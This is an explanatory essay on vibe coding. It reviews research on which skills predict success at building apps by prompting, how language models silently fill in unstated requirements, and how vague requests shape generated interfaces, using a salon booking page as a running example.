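In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students in Zurich build small web apps by prompting. They preregistered the study, publishing their questions and planned analyses before collecting the data. They also measured what the students knew separately from what they typed, which was not possible in Anthropic's comparison of novices and experts. However, they measured knowledge of computer science, not of the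 app's subject.

The students were 25 on average, about half studied engineering or technology, and all had advanced English. They had all taken an introductory computer science course and used language models for programming, so none was a complete novice.

Each student worked on three tasks. For the first two, the researchers chose a meal planner and a tool that combined exam scheduling with course registration, from ideas proposed and rated by eight people experienced in vibe coding. Students had to rebuild an existing app in one of these tasks and add features to an existing app in the other. The researchers designed the third app themselves and deliberately gave it meaningless labels. A model can infer what a meal planner should do from the many examples in its training data, but it can't infer an app's purpose from meaningless labels.

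As in the earlier experiment, the students got no written description to copy. They explored a working sample app, with a banner to alert them to any feature they had missed, and had to put the requirements into their own words. In all but three of the 300 submissions, the student had tried every feature before handing in the result.

The students worked on a website that resembled commercial tools such as Replit and Lovable, with a chat on the left and the running app on the right. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, wrote the code. Students could return to an earlier version of the app, but they couldn't see any code, and the site blurred the text that the model produced while it worked. Each task had a time limit.

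One of the researchers graded the finished apps without knowing who had made them, giving each core feature one of four grades, from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". Colours and layout did not count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.45, and the best student averaged 0.83 over the three tasks. If the four grades are evenly spaced, an app that met expectations on every feature would score 0.67. The average student fell well short of that, despite having a capable model and a working example to look at. Some of the shortfall was due to the time limit, which several students reached when they were close to a correct solution.

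The students also took three tests. In the writing test, they had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept from their studies to an educated reader outside the field, in 300 to 450 words. Two graders marked the essays for clarity, organisation and language, and a third stepped in when they disagreed by more than ten points out of 100. In the computer science test, the students answered 12 questions from an established test that uses an invented, simplified programming language, so that knowing a particular real language gives no advantage. The questions covered definitions, following a program step by step and completing unfinished code. The third test measured general reasoning with puzzles about words, patterns, letter series and rotated shapes.

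| Test | Correlation with app score | After controlling for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so all three are modest. Computer science and writing together account for about 21% of the differences between students' app scores. Adding computer science to writing alone raises the share explained by 12.5 percentage points, while adding writing to computer science alone raises it by about 6. Thorgeirsson and colleagues say that computer science contributes roughly twice as much, but the estimates for the two skills overlap widely, so the true ratio could easily be different. The two test scores were almost unrelated, so the good writers and the good computer scientists were mostly different people.

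The correlation for computer science remains after controlling for reasoning, which means comparing students with the same reasoning score. For writing, the remaining correlation of 0.19 could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but it could also be as large as the one for computer science, so this is weak evidence that writing doesn't matter.

The control also leaves some differences in reasoning in the results, because the reasoning test was not very reliable (0.625, where 1 means no random error). The standard correction for this lowers the figure for computer science from 0.28 to about 0.20. Correcting for errors in the computer science test as well raises it to about 0.25. General ability explains part of the advantage of students who know computer science, but probably not all of it.

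The correlation with writing was no higher for the app with meaningless labels (0.24) than for the task of adding features (0.25). Thorgeirsson and colleagues had expected writing to matter most for that app, because the model could not fill gaps from its knowledge of similar apps.

### Why computer science helps people who never see the code

The website hid the code from everyone, so the students who were better at computer science could not have built better apps by reading and correcting what the model wrote. They also didn't seem to have had more practice with language models. How often students said they used such models was unrelated to their computer science scores, and frequent users built slightly worse apps (a correlation of −0.26). The sample apps and the banner also make it unlikely that the students with higher scores did better because they found more of the features.

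One possible explanation, suggested by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, is that computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts and think through the steps of a procedure, skills that also help them describe software. They also suggest that its vocabulary helps students write better prompts. The substitution experiment by Lucchetti and colleagues is evidence against the vocabulary explanation, at least for short functions, because correcting the terms made no reliable difference.

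Computer science may also help after the model has built something. Suppose a meal planner shows the wrong total after the user removes a meal. A student who knows that programs store a value and display it in separate steps might report that the total doesn't update on removal. Another student might write only that the total is wrong, and leave the model to find out when and why. The students differ in how well they diagnose the fault, though their original descriptions of the planner might have been equally good.

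One of the eight experts graded all the prompts that each student had written for a task on coherence, clarity of instructions and suitable complexity, without seeing the app or the essay. These grades had a correlation of 0.48 with the app scores, higher than any of the three tests. They also accounted for about half of the link between essay writing and app scores, which fits the explanation that good writers build better apps because they write better prompts.

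Thorgeirsson and colleagues ran this analysis only for writing. The same analysis for computer science would show whether those students also wrote better prompts or gained their advantage in some other way. Even then, cause and effect would be hard to separate, because the expert graded the whole series of prompts and, as with Anthropic's expertise ratings, a failing app may have made the later ones worse.

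Students who used a more varied vocabulary in their prompts tended to build better apps, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34 on two measures. The variety may be a sign of more complete requests, because a prompt that covers more features needs more different words. If so, this result doesn't contradict the finding that words hardly matter. The study did not count how many of the sample app's features each student mentioned, which would have tested this explanation directly.

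The study also can't show that taking a computer science course would help, because students who do well in computer science may be more interested in software or more patient with it. To test that, researchers would have to assign some people to a course at random and compare the apps both groups build afterwards. Everyone in the study had some training, so it can't show how a person with none would do. The low average score may be the most relevant result for the salon owner, because it means that a clear view of the requirements was not enough to get them built, even for university students who knew some programming.

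### Who can check the result

Students in both experiments had help spotting errors, but people building a new app don't have that help. Nguyen and colleagues asked students whether the final program for each problem was correct, and in about 50 of 960 cases the student said yes even though the website had shown a failed example.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed people who have to judge their software without such help. They used the recruitment site Prolific to find 162 people who practise vibe coding, 54 in each of three groups. The non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming, the novices had done some coursework or small projects, and the professionals had written or reviewed code in a job or in research. Of the non-developers, 46% coded only by vibe coding.

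Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I let the AI write most or all of the code with little intervention | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I provide detailed context, such as data or examples | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
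| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Non-developers did not differ reliably from the other groups in their awareness that code can look right and be wrong, or in whether they tested carefully. But when something broke, they were more likely than professionals to write another prompt instead of looking for the fault, and more likely than both other groups to give up because the code made no sense to them. They were also less likely to give the model detailed context at the start.

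About 45% of professionals said that they always check AI-generated code before using it. Non-developers checked less often, and they were the only group in which anyone said "never". Yet they claimed to test or review as carefully as professionals. Perhaps the groups mean different things by careful testing or review. A professional may read the code and run tests, while a salon owner may click through the booking page once and see that it works.

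The differences between the groups are small. Group membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in prompting again and 7% of the variation in giving up. The differences disappear once the analysis includes how much people use AI for coding, how long they have done so and how much they code without it. People who code more without AI check more often and are less likely to respond to an error with another prompt, which suggests that regular practice matters more than which group someone belongs to. Training is still relevant, because the amount of coding without AI is a large part of what separates the groups. About half of the professionals do at least 11 hours of it a week. None of the factors had a reliable effect of its own on giving up over unreadable code.

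All of this is self-reported, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The groups are also somewhat unstable, since 25 of the 96 participants whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire had put themselves in a different group four weeks before. Fawzy and colleagues say their results may show a gap between perception and action, in which everyone knows the risks but only some can act on them, and they want observational studies to test this. The survey also asked about bugs and not about mismatches. A non-developer who knows the subject may be much better at noticing mismatches than bugs, provided the mismatches appear on the screen.

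## How models fill in what the request did not say

If the salon owner's request never mentions cancellations, the finished page will still either allow them or not. Without a cancel button, customers have to phone. A running program does one particular thing whenever somebody clicks, so a model that writes a whole program from one sentence has to decide everything the sentence left out. It usually does so without telling the user.

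### Why the model returns one finished program

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities come from training on a huge amount of text, including a lot of code. Details in the request, such as that the page is for a hair salon, shift these probabilities. Where the request leaves something out, the model continues with what tends to appear in similar programs. If most booking pages in the training data offer half-hour slots, the new page probably will too. That choice then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the rest of the code is likely to fit it.

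This explains what the model guesses, but a model with only this first stage of training (a base model) does not reliably answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced what looks like a calendar of legal deadlines. Such a model might well continue the salon owner's sentence with a second customer's request.

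Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of requests with good answers and then on people's judgements of its own answers. Kutomanov (2026) recounts in *Instruction Capacity* that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the judging stage works. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted ratings, while limiting how far it moves from the original model.

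Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to guess what the user means instead of asking. Raters usually judge only the next response. A complete answer can impress them immediately, but a question's value depends on how the model uses the reply, which they never see. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a question about football for only one sport, without asking which one the user meant.

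The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues offer it as speculation. They did show that the way of judging matters. Three small models improved by 4–5% on their accuracy measure when the researchers rated each clarifying question by the answer a simulated user eventually received. However, the test used short factual questions, and showing that training can change a habit does not prove that training caused it.

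### Choices nobody announces

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls a choice an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code acts on it, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently.

One of Wu's examples is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, which proves that the user has logged in. A typical generated program has fewer than a dozen lines, and its login page works for anyone who tries it. But the program protects the passwords with MD5, a weak and outdated method, and issues tokens that never expire. It also keeps the sessions only in the computer's memory, so a restart would log everybody out.

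Requests for simple arithmetic also leave choices open. When GPT-4o was asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, it wrote seven lines of code that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers. The code stops at the first pair and returns an empty list if there is none.

Wu's collection of 180 small tasks contains 676 such choices, between two and five per task. Choices about checking inputs appear in 86% of the tasks and choices about handling errors in 81%, but choices about storage appear in only 4% and about security in 3%. The last two figures are low because general coding exercises seldom store anything or need protecting, so they don't show how often these choices arise in an app that holds customers' telephone numbers. Many of the other choices hardly matter. For example, Wu counts the choice between a fast and a slow method in 76% of the tasks, but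 both methods usually give the same answer, so this choice does not fit the third condition well.

### How often the guesses are right

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that nobody stated. The study covered the standing instructions that developers write for applications built on a language model, such as a travel adviser that serves thousands of customers. The model had to explain code, give travel advice or write product descriptions for an online shop. None of these tasks produces software, so the results are indirect evidence about software built by AI.

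For each task, GPT-4o extracted requirements from prompts that developers had published, brainstormed ways an answer could disappoint, and used the mistakes of three smaller models to identify requirements. The researchers dropped near-duplicates and very narrow requirements, and three people who knew the subject marked those they considered important. This left 20 requirements per task. The travel adviser, for example, should point out visa rules and warn about weather that could spoil the planned activities.

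The researchers arranged the 20 requirements in a circle and wrote 20 prompts, each containing ten consecutive requirements, so that every requirement was missing from half the prompts. Each model answered 100 test requests under each prompt. A script or another language model then checked the answers against all 20 requirements, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of these checks.

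The three models were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Current models are several generations ahead, so the exact percentages no longer describe what a user would get.

When a prompt left out a requirement, the share of answers that met it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met the missing requirement in at least 98% of its answers. For 65% of the requirements, at least one of the 30 combinations of model and prompt reached that level, but a user gets only one combination.

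| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models met it reliably without being told |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every answer | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |
| Came from developers' own prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Came from smaller models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The overall 41.1% depends heavily on this mix. Of the 60 requirements, 25 came from lists of things that smaller models had got wrong, so models were likely to miss them. Only five concerned format, so the 70.7% is not very reliable. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the overall rate was 25.1%.

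The worrying result for the salon concerns requirements that apply only in some situations. Models reached the 98% level in fewer than a quarter of these cases, even though an answer passed automatically whenever the requirement did not apply. An adviser that never mentioned visas, for example, would have passed on every domestic trip. Many of the rules that differ between salons also apply only in some situations, such as a longer slot for colouring or later closing on Thursdays.

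Correct guesses were also unstable. When the prompt mentioned a different set of other requirements, the success rate for an unstated requirement moved more than twice as much as for a stated one. Yang and colleagues then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, the success rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, product descriptions from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version.

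Yang and colleagues think this matters less to people who need one good result than to developers whose prompts run every day. The salon owner is somewhere in between. The guesses are already written into the finished page's code, so they stay the same when the model changes. But if the owner asks for the page again a year later, or has a newer model rewrite part of it, the same wording may produce different cancellation rules.

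Newer models still guess badly on real jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 100 commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000, and wrote tests for 512 requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the requirements and GLM-5.3 Flash met 36.0% when given only the client's incomplete request and the supplied files. When given the complete requirements, they met 93.2% and 91.1%. These were the two cheapest models in the study, and stronger ones may guess better. Some failures are also a little unfair, because the tests require the program to take its input in a set form that a model might have no way to guess.

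Without the missing requirements, only 6 and 5 of the 100 jobs passed every test, compared with 75 and 71 when the requirements were supplied. Independent guesses would do even worse. A job has about five requirements, so if each guess had a 37.5% chance of being right, less than 1% of jobs would pass. Correct guesses therefore cluster in certain jobs, probably the ones where the client wanted something ordinary.

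### Writing everything down

Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy, because Yang and colleagues found that models became less reliable at meeting requirements when a prompt contained many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, as when an explanation had to suit complete beginners and also describe how the code handles errors. Models also met some requirements less often when there was no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

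Yang and colleagues call stating every requirement an "anti-pattern", but their results don't fully support this. On the two additional tasks, models met 78.5% of the requirements in a list of 19, and only 59.5% of the requirements that a prompt left out. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models are more likely to meet a requirement in a long list than one the prompt leaves out.

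The researchers also built a method for choosing which requirements to state. It tries a prompt that states some of them, measures how many requirements the answers meet (stated or not), and uses the results to choose the next combination. Nineteen requirements allow 2^19, or about 524,000, combinations, and the method tried nine. On Llama it raised accuracy by 3.8 points and cut prompt length by more than 40%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, which improved by 8.7 points, while code explanations improved by 1.9 and travel advice by 0.7. A second method, which reworded and regrouped the requirements, gained 5.8 points.

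In a separate test, a coding agent running a small Qwen model built websites under 25 rules about code and styling. It followed 44.1% of them at first, 47.4% after the selection method and 53.5% after the rewording. Both methods need a full list of requirements and an automatic check for each, and a salon owner who had those would already have closed most of the specification gap.

Current models can follow longer lists of requirements, but only up to a point. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and four other models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed all of them. This is a strict test, because a model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would obey all of them in less than 2% of its answers. In an earlier experiment that Kutomanov reviews, the best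 of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words in a report, and the strongest reasoning models made almost no errors until the list reached a critical length. The salon page has ten open choices, so the risk of overloading the model is a poor reason to leave any of them out of the request.

### When extra detail misleads

How much harm an omission does depends on what else the request contains. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) damaged the descriptions of 164 short programming exercises and 1,055 programming contest problems in different ways. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program for each version. The table gives the average change in the share of correct programs, in percentage points.

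| Damage to the description | Short exercises | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Precise terms made vaguer | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing errors added | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Contest problems repeat much of the same information in prose, lists of limits and worked examples, so a model can often use one part to recover a detail missing from another. The short exercises give it much less to use when a detail is missing. The salon owner's sentence, which has no worked examples, is closer to the exercises.

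The average changes on contest problems are small because gains and losses nearly cancel. With vaguer wording, a typical model solved 41 problems that it had failed before and failed 43 that it had solved. On 69 problems, at least two of the ten models went from a wrong program to a right one. The paper calls these improvements consistent, but on 36 of the 69 at least one other model went from right to wrong. On the remaining 33, the vaguer wording helped some models and hurt none.

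Akli and colleagues looked for details in the original wording that had misled models. One problem asked for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The traveller has to go out and back along most roads, but can cover the longest route through the network just once, so the answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that route. The original description included a limit of a billion units on the length of any road. The model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route, and got 14 instead of 11. When the limit was removed from the description, the model used the right method.

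In another problem, people exchange each country's currency for the next country's, and the program must find the most they can end up with in the last country's currency. The model worked backwards from the last country, so money exchanged early was not carried forward, and its answer was 3 instead of 5. When the problem used the words "resources" and "entities" instead of currencies and countries, the model worked forwards and got it right. Akli and colleagues think the word "currency" led the model to use a familiar but unsuitable method.

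This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it by reading pairs of programs and did not test it by changing one word at a time. The number of improved problems is also close to what chance would produce. If each model's new successes fell at random among the 1,055 problems, about 58 problems would improve in two or more models. For deleted constraints, the same calculation gives about 31, and the study found 27. The experiment does show that small changes in wording can make a model succeed or fail on a difficult problem.

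Even if the explanation is right, it is not a reason to leave out requirements. The limit on road length does not affect which method is correct, and the countries are only background. A salon owner could conclude that background remarks and half-remembered technical terms may do harm, but that the request should still include the length of a colouring appointment.

### When every attempt agrees

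A cautious user might run the same request several times. If the resulting pages differ, the request evidently left something open, and if they all work the same way, it seems to have been clear. Several research tools use this reasoning to detect ambiguous requests.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs for the same description. They ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped them by output. They use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where all ten programs fall into one group, meaning the model has settled on a single reading of the description. The collapse is harmless if that reading is the intended one and "detrimental" if it is not, but only someone who knows the intention can tell which.

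One exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and pieces of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the person who set the exercise wanted the largest whole number.

The main test used 378 short exercises whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten programs written for an exercise behaved identically on 50–73% of the exercises. On 23–55%, all ten were wrong in the same way, compared with 10–16% for the original descriptions, so agreement does not show that the model understood the request. Programs disagreed more often, on average, when the description was defective, which makes disagreement a useful warning.

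A model picks tokens from the same probabilities on every attempt, so ten attempts are more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. If a model follows one reading of a request 97% of the time, ten attempts will all follow it 74% of the time. By the formula that Richter and Papadakis use, ten matching programs rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that would appear in more than about 26% of attempts. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 attempts, which would cost over $391 for the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 identical programs would show only which reading the model tends to choose, and that tendency comes from other people's software.

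A model that asks the user a question only when its own attempts differ has the same weakness. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, between 11% and 50% of tasks ended in a wrong program without the model asking any questions.

Richter and Papadakis relied on artificial defects, and real users may leave out different things. A person would also have missed some of the hidden intentions, since few programmers would guess that "maximum value" excludes decimals. On contest problems, models agreed on a wrong answer for 18–32% of the original descriptions, and removing information barely changed this, probably because of the problems' difficulty more than ambiguity.

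### When leaving something unsaid is safe

Leaving a detail out of a request does no harm if the user would accept any sensible choice. The salon owner may not mind whether new bookings are announced by email or shown in a calendar. If the owner does mind, the risk depends on how common that preference is and how soon the owner would notice a wrong guess.

Models fill in unstated details most reliably when nearly everyone wants the same thing. A salon owner who requests a booking page doesn't need to say that it should be in the language of the request or show free times in order. But if the salon is open from Tuesday to Saturday, the agent can't learn that from other salons' pages and has to guess unless the project's files contain the hours. The owner would notice a wrong guess on the first visit to the page and could correct it with one more message.

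Rules that apply only occasionally are especially risky to leave out of a request, because models guess them badly and users rarely see them broken. Yang and colleagues calculate that a person must inspect ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) examples to have a 95% chance of catching a violation, where p is the chance that any one example reveals it. Suppose one booking in five is for colouring, and the page gives half of those too little time. Then p is 0.1, and the owner would need to make 29 test bookings. Stating in the request that colouring takes two hours would be much quicker.

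Password storage fails this test because p is zero for someone who checks the page only by clicking through it. The usual choice may be good or, as in Wu's login example, bad, and the owner can't find out which by making test bookings.

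## Vague requests for interfaces

A salon owner can judge the look of a booking page within seconds, but can't judge its password storage that way. Wrong guesses about the interface, the part of a program that people see and use, are therefore easy to notice. They are still hard to prevent, because most people recognise a design they like far more easily than they can describe one in advance.

### One profile page, three levels of detail

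The Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies usability and trains designers, tested how much the wording of a request for an interface matters. For *Good from Afar, But Far from Good*, published on 24 October 2025, the group had AI tools redesign its profile page for people registered for its live online courses.

The group tried three kinds of tool. Static design tools produce a picture of a page, code generators produce a page that runs, and general chatbots can attempt either. Some prompts described the page broadly, some described it in detail, and some combined text with a sketch, a mockup (a realistic picture of the finished page) or a frame from Figma, a program many designers use to draw interfaces. The evaluators then used heuristics, which are general principles of good interface design, to compare the results with a page by the group's own designer.

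In a second article, *Prompt to Design Interfaces* (5 December 2025), the group reported that a detailed prompt produced good pages that resembled the designer's, while a vague prompt produced inconsistent and unpredictable ones. Some of these had large boxes that each held a single unimportant number.

Boxes like these are common on business dashboards, where a manager may want to see the month's sales at a glance. Someone who has signed up for a course is more likely to want the start time and the link to join. Without this information, a tool can still produce a tidy page, but it may give the most space to the wrong facts. A vague request can therefore leave out both how the page should look and what matters most to its users.

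The first article, *Good from Afar, But Far from Good*, is more pessimistic than the second. It concludes that the tools can't weigh design tradeoffs or produce thoughtful designs "without extensive guidance from humans". The two articles' conclusions can both be true, since a detailed prompt is a form of extensive guidance. But usability specialists wrote the detailed prompt. If it described decisions that the group's designer had already made, it is not surprising that the results looked like the designer's page. A salon owner writing a prompt has no designer's decisions to describe.

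The test covered only one page, and a comparison by experts can't show whether course attendees would have found their class faster on one version than on another. The group also earns money by training designers, who are likely to welcome the finding that the tools lack an experienced designer's judgement. The tools may also have changed in the year since the test.

UI-Bench, a benchmark by Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), covers many more designs. Ten text-to-app tools built sites from the same 30 prompts, and experts compared the resulting 300 sites in pairs. They made more than 4,000 judgements, or about three for each pair of tools on each prompt. A method derived from TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate video game players, turned these judgements into a ranking. But the experts judged visual excellence, so a good-looking site could win even if its intended user would have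 rejected it. The ranking also doesn't measure how much a fuller prompt would have helped.

### What a style name adds

The Nielsen Norman Group uses a conference page to show how a request for a certain look can become more exact. The first version describes the page as "trendy", the second lists visual features, and the third specifies neobrutalism, a style of web design with thick black outlines, flat bright colours, heavy lettering and hard-edged shadows.

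Asking for a "trendy" interface rules out very little. A law firm and a record label would mean different things by the word, and both might mean something else in two years. A list of features narrows the choice, but "bright colours and thick borders" still leaves the model to decide which colours, how thick, and how the parts fit together. Naming a style settles many of these choices at once, probably because the model has learned from many pages and articles which choices usually go together.

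The user has to know the style's name, though. A salon owner might love neobrutalist pages without knowing the word, and many attractive pages don't belong to a named style. The group therefore also recommends giving the tool visual references, such as a screenshot. An image conveys colours and proportions that the user couldn't put into words, but it doesn't show which of them the user cares about. An owner who sends in a competitor's page for its generous spacing may get the competitor's colours as well. Adding a sentence about what to copy would reduce that risk.

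A style name or a screenshot of somebody else's page doesn't show what matters to this page's users. Mock data (realistic sample content), which the group recommends, helps more. If the salon owner pastes in the real price list, the tool has to fit in "Full head colour, two hours". The list is also evidence that appointments vary in length, which the owner might never have thought to mention. The group recommends code snippets too, but a non-expert may not know where to find any.

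### The articulation barrier

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen argues that many people can't describe in writing what they want from an interface. In *Prompt Augmentation*, Nielsen (2025) distinguishes the "delivery gap", between what the user asked for and what the AI returned, from the "articulation barrier", between what the user needs and what they manage to express. A better model can narrow the delivery gap, but it still has only the user's words to work from.

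Nielsen estimates that having to write prompts favors the 5% of people with exceptional literacy skills. About half of adults in countries such as the United States and Germany count as low-literacy users. Most of them can read simple texts but struggle to write complex descriptions. Nielsen also points to the early demand for prompt engineers, people who write prompts for a living, as evidence that many professionals couldn't do this well themselves.

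General literacy figures are indirect evidence, because they don't measure how well people describe an app. In Thorgeirsson and colleagues' experiment, good writers built only somewhat better apps. But the participants were students, and a group with few weak writers can make writing skill look less important than it is. The grades also didn't cover colours and layout, where Nielsen's argument is most plausible.

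In a paper for the 2026 Graphics Interface conference, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the blank chat box. Users start with little idea of how to structure a request, so they write a vague prompt and continue by trial and error. If this is right, good writers will struggle too, because they also don't know what to mention.

Nielsen describes six design patterns that let users choose or edit instead of writing everything themselves.

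| Pattern | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style gallery | Picks a look from sample pictures | Freepik sorts visual effects into colour, camera and lighting |
| Prompt rewrite | Edits a longer version that the AI has written | Leonardo expands a one-line request for a picture |
| Targeted prompt rewrite | Gives the AI one direction for changing the prompt | "Add dramatic lighting" |
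| Related prompts | Clicks on a suggested next request | Perplexity offers follow-up questions |
| Prompt builder | Chooses from menus | Google's Imagen offers about four choices per menu |
| Parametrization | Moves a slider | ChatGPT adjusts a text's reading level, from kindergarten to graduate school |

With a few clicks, a user can choose among 4^5 = 1,024 combinations from five menus with four choices each, as many as the ten two-way choices about the salon page allow. The user only has to recognise the right option in each menu.

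A prompt rewrite also lets the user see and correct the tool's guesses. When Nielsen asked Leonardo for a puzzled robot, the tool expanded the request with a chrome finish, neon accents and a deep blue background. Nielsen had mentioned none of these, so the tool was guessing, as a coding agent would. But the new prompt spelled out these guesses, and Nielsen could edit them before asking for another picture.

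Users also have to understand the options. The voice generator ElevenLabs has a slider called "Stability", and Nielsen learned by trial and error that a low setting makes the voice sound more excited. A slider for "corner radius" might also confuse a salon owner.

Most of Nielsen's examples come from tools for pictures, video and speech, and there is little evidence of how well the patterns work. Perplexity's chief executive said user engagement doubled after the company added follow-up questions, but people can click more without getting closer to what they wanted. Nielsen expects the patterns to lower the barrier without removing it, and calls for research on whether experienced users still need them.

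Users can also respond to a draft of the interface itself. In *User-Centered Design with AI in the Loop* (2025), a team made prototypes with the code generators v0 and Bolt.new, discussed alternative designs with experts in the software's subject, and reported getting rich feedback. But this is a single case study, and the experts did not generate the prototypes themselves. To test Nielsen's remedies on apps, researchers would have to ask people without design training to request a page they really need, some using a blank box and others a gallery or menus, and then have them judge the results.

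### Why unspecified designs look alike

Two salon owners who don't say how their pages should look may well get similar ones, since a model fills gaps with what is most common in its training data. bejranonda calls this "distributional convergence" in *frontend-aesthetics*, a set of instructions based on Anthropic's design advice. Users call the result "AI slop", and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, lists typical signs of it, such as the fonts Inter and Roboto, purple gradients on white backgrounds, and predictable layouts.

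If a user forbids a model's most common choice, the model may just switch to its next most common one. Suppose a model picks the font Inter 60% of the time, Space Grotesk 25% and other fonts 15%. If the user rules out Inter and the other fonts keep their relative odds, the model will pick Space Grotesk about 63% of the time, and the pages will look as alike as before. Anthropic's sample instructions tell the model to avoid Inter and then warn it against settling on Space Grotesk.

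Newer models still have default styles, though these may differ from those of older models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a persistent house style of cream backgrounds, serif headings and terracotta accents. According to Anthropic, it suits hospitality and portfolio sites but not dashboards, finance or healthcare. It might look good on the salon's page, but a nearby salon could get the same design. Instructions like "make it clean and minimal" tend to move the model to another fixed set of colours. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* contains a similar warning.

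Anthropic recommends two remedies. The first is to specify an alternative exactly. Its sample request, for a brand of supplements, gives five colour codes, the corner rounding in pixels and the length of button animations in milliseconds. Few salon owners could write this. The sample also sets some text at 4 to 6 pixels, when browsers normally show text at 16. If the model follows explicit specifications precisely, as Anthropic says it does, hardly anyone will be able to read that text.

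The second remedy is to have the model propose four visual directions and let the user pick one before it builds anything. This suits people who can recognise but not describe what they like. However, each option in Anthropic's sample prompt consists of two colour codes, a typeface name and a one-line rationale. A salon owner who can't picture "#F4F1EA" would do better to ask for four small sample pages.

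Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, a file of instructions that Claude can load for interface work, tells the model to act as the lead designer at a small studio whose client has already rejected proposals that felt templated, and to take one aesthetic risk. If the request doesn't specify what the product is, the model has to choose a concrete subject itself. The page may be more distinctive as a result, but the model is still guessing, and an owner who wanted an ordinary booking page may prefer a more conventional design.

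### A bare request for a dashboard

In its current guidance, Anthropic calls the request "Create an analytics dashboard" less effective than a version that also asks for as many relevant features and interactions as possible. The longer version will probably produce a fuller dashboard, but the additions could easily be unimportant numbers, because the request still leaves out which figures to show, who will read them and what they will use them for. The model also has to guess at more choices with each extra feature. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), an employee says of work with Claude in general that more work brings more unknowns.

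Anthropic advises users to ask for extras because many of its newer models take requests more literally. In its 2025 *Claude 4 best practices*, it told users that they might have to request the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 don't infer requests that the user didn't make. They are especially literal at low effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks.

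Given only a request for a dashboard, a model that follows instructions literally will probably add fewer extras, such as a date filter or a button for exporting the data. It still has to guess which figures, layout and colours the user wants, because every dashboard needs them, and it is more likely to leave out optional features that the user forgot to mention. On the salon's page, the model would still have to guess the opening hours, but it could leave out online cancellation.

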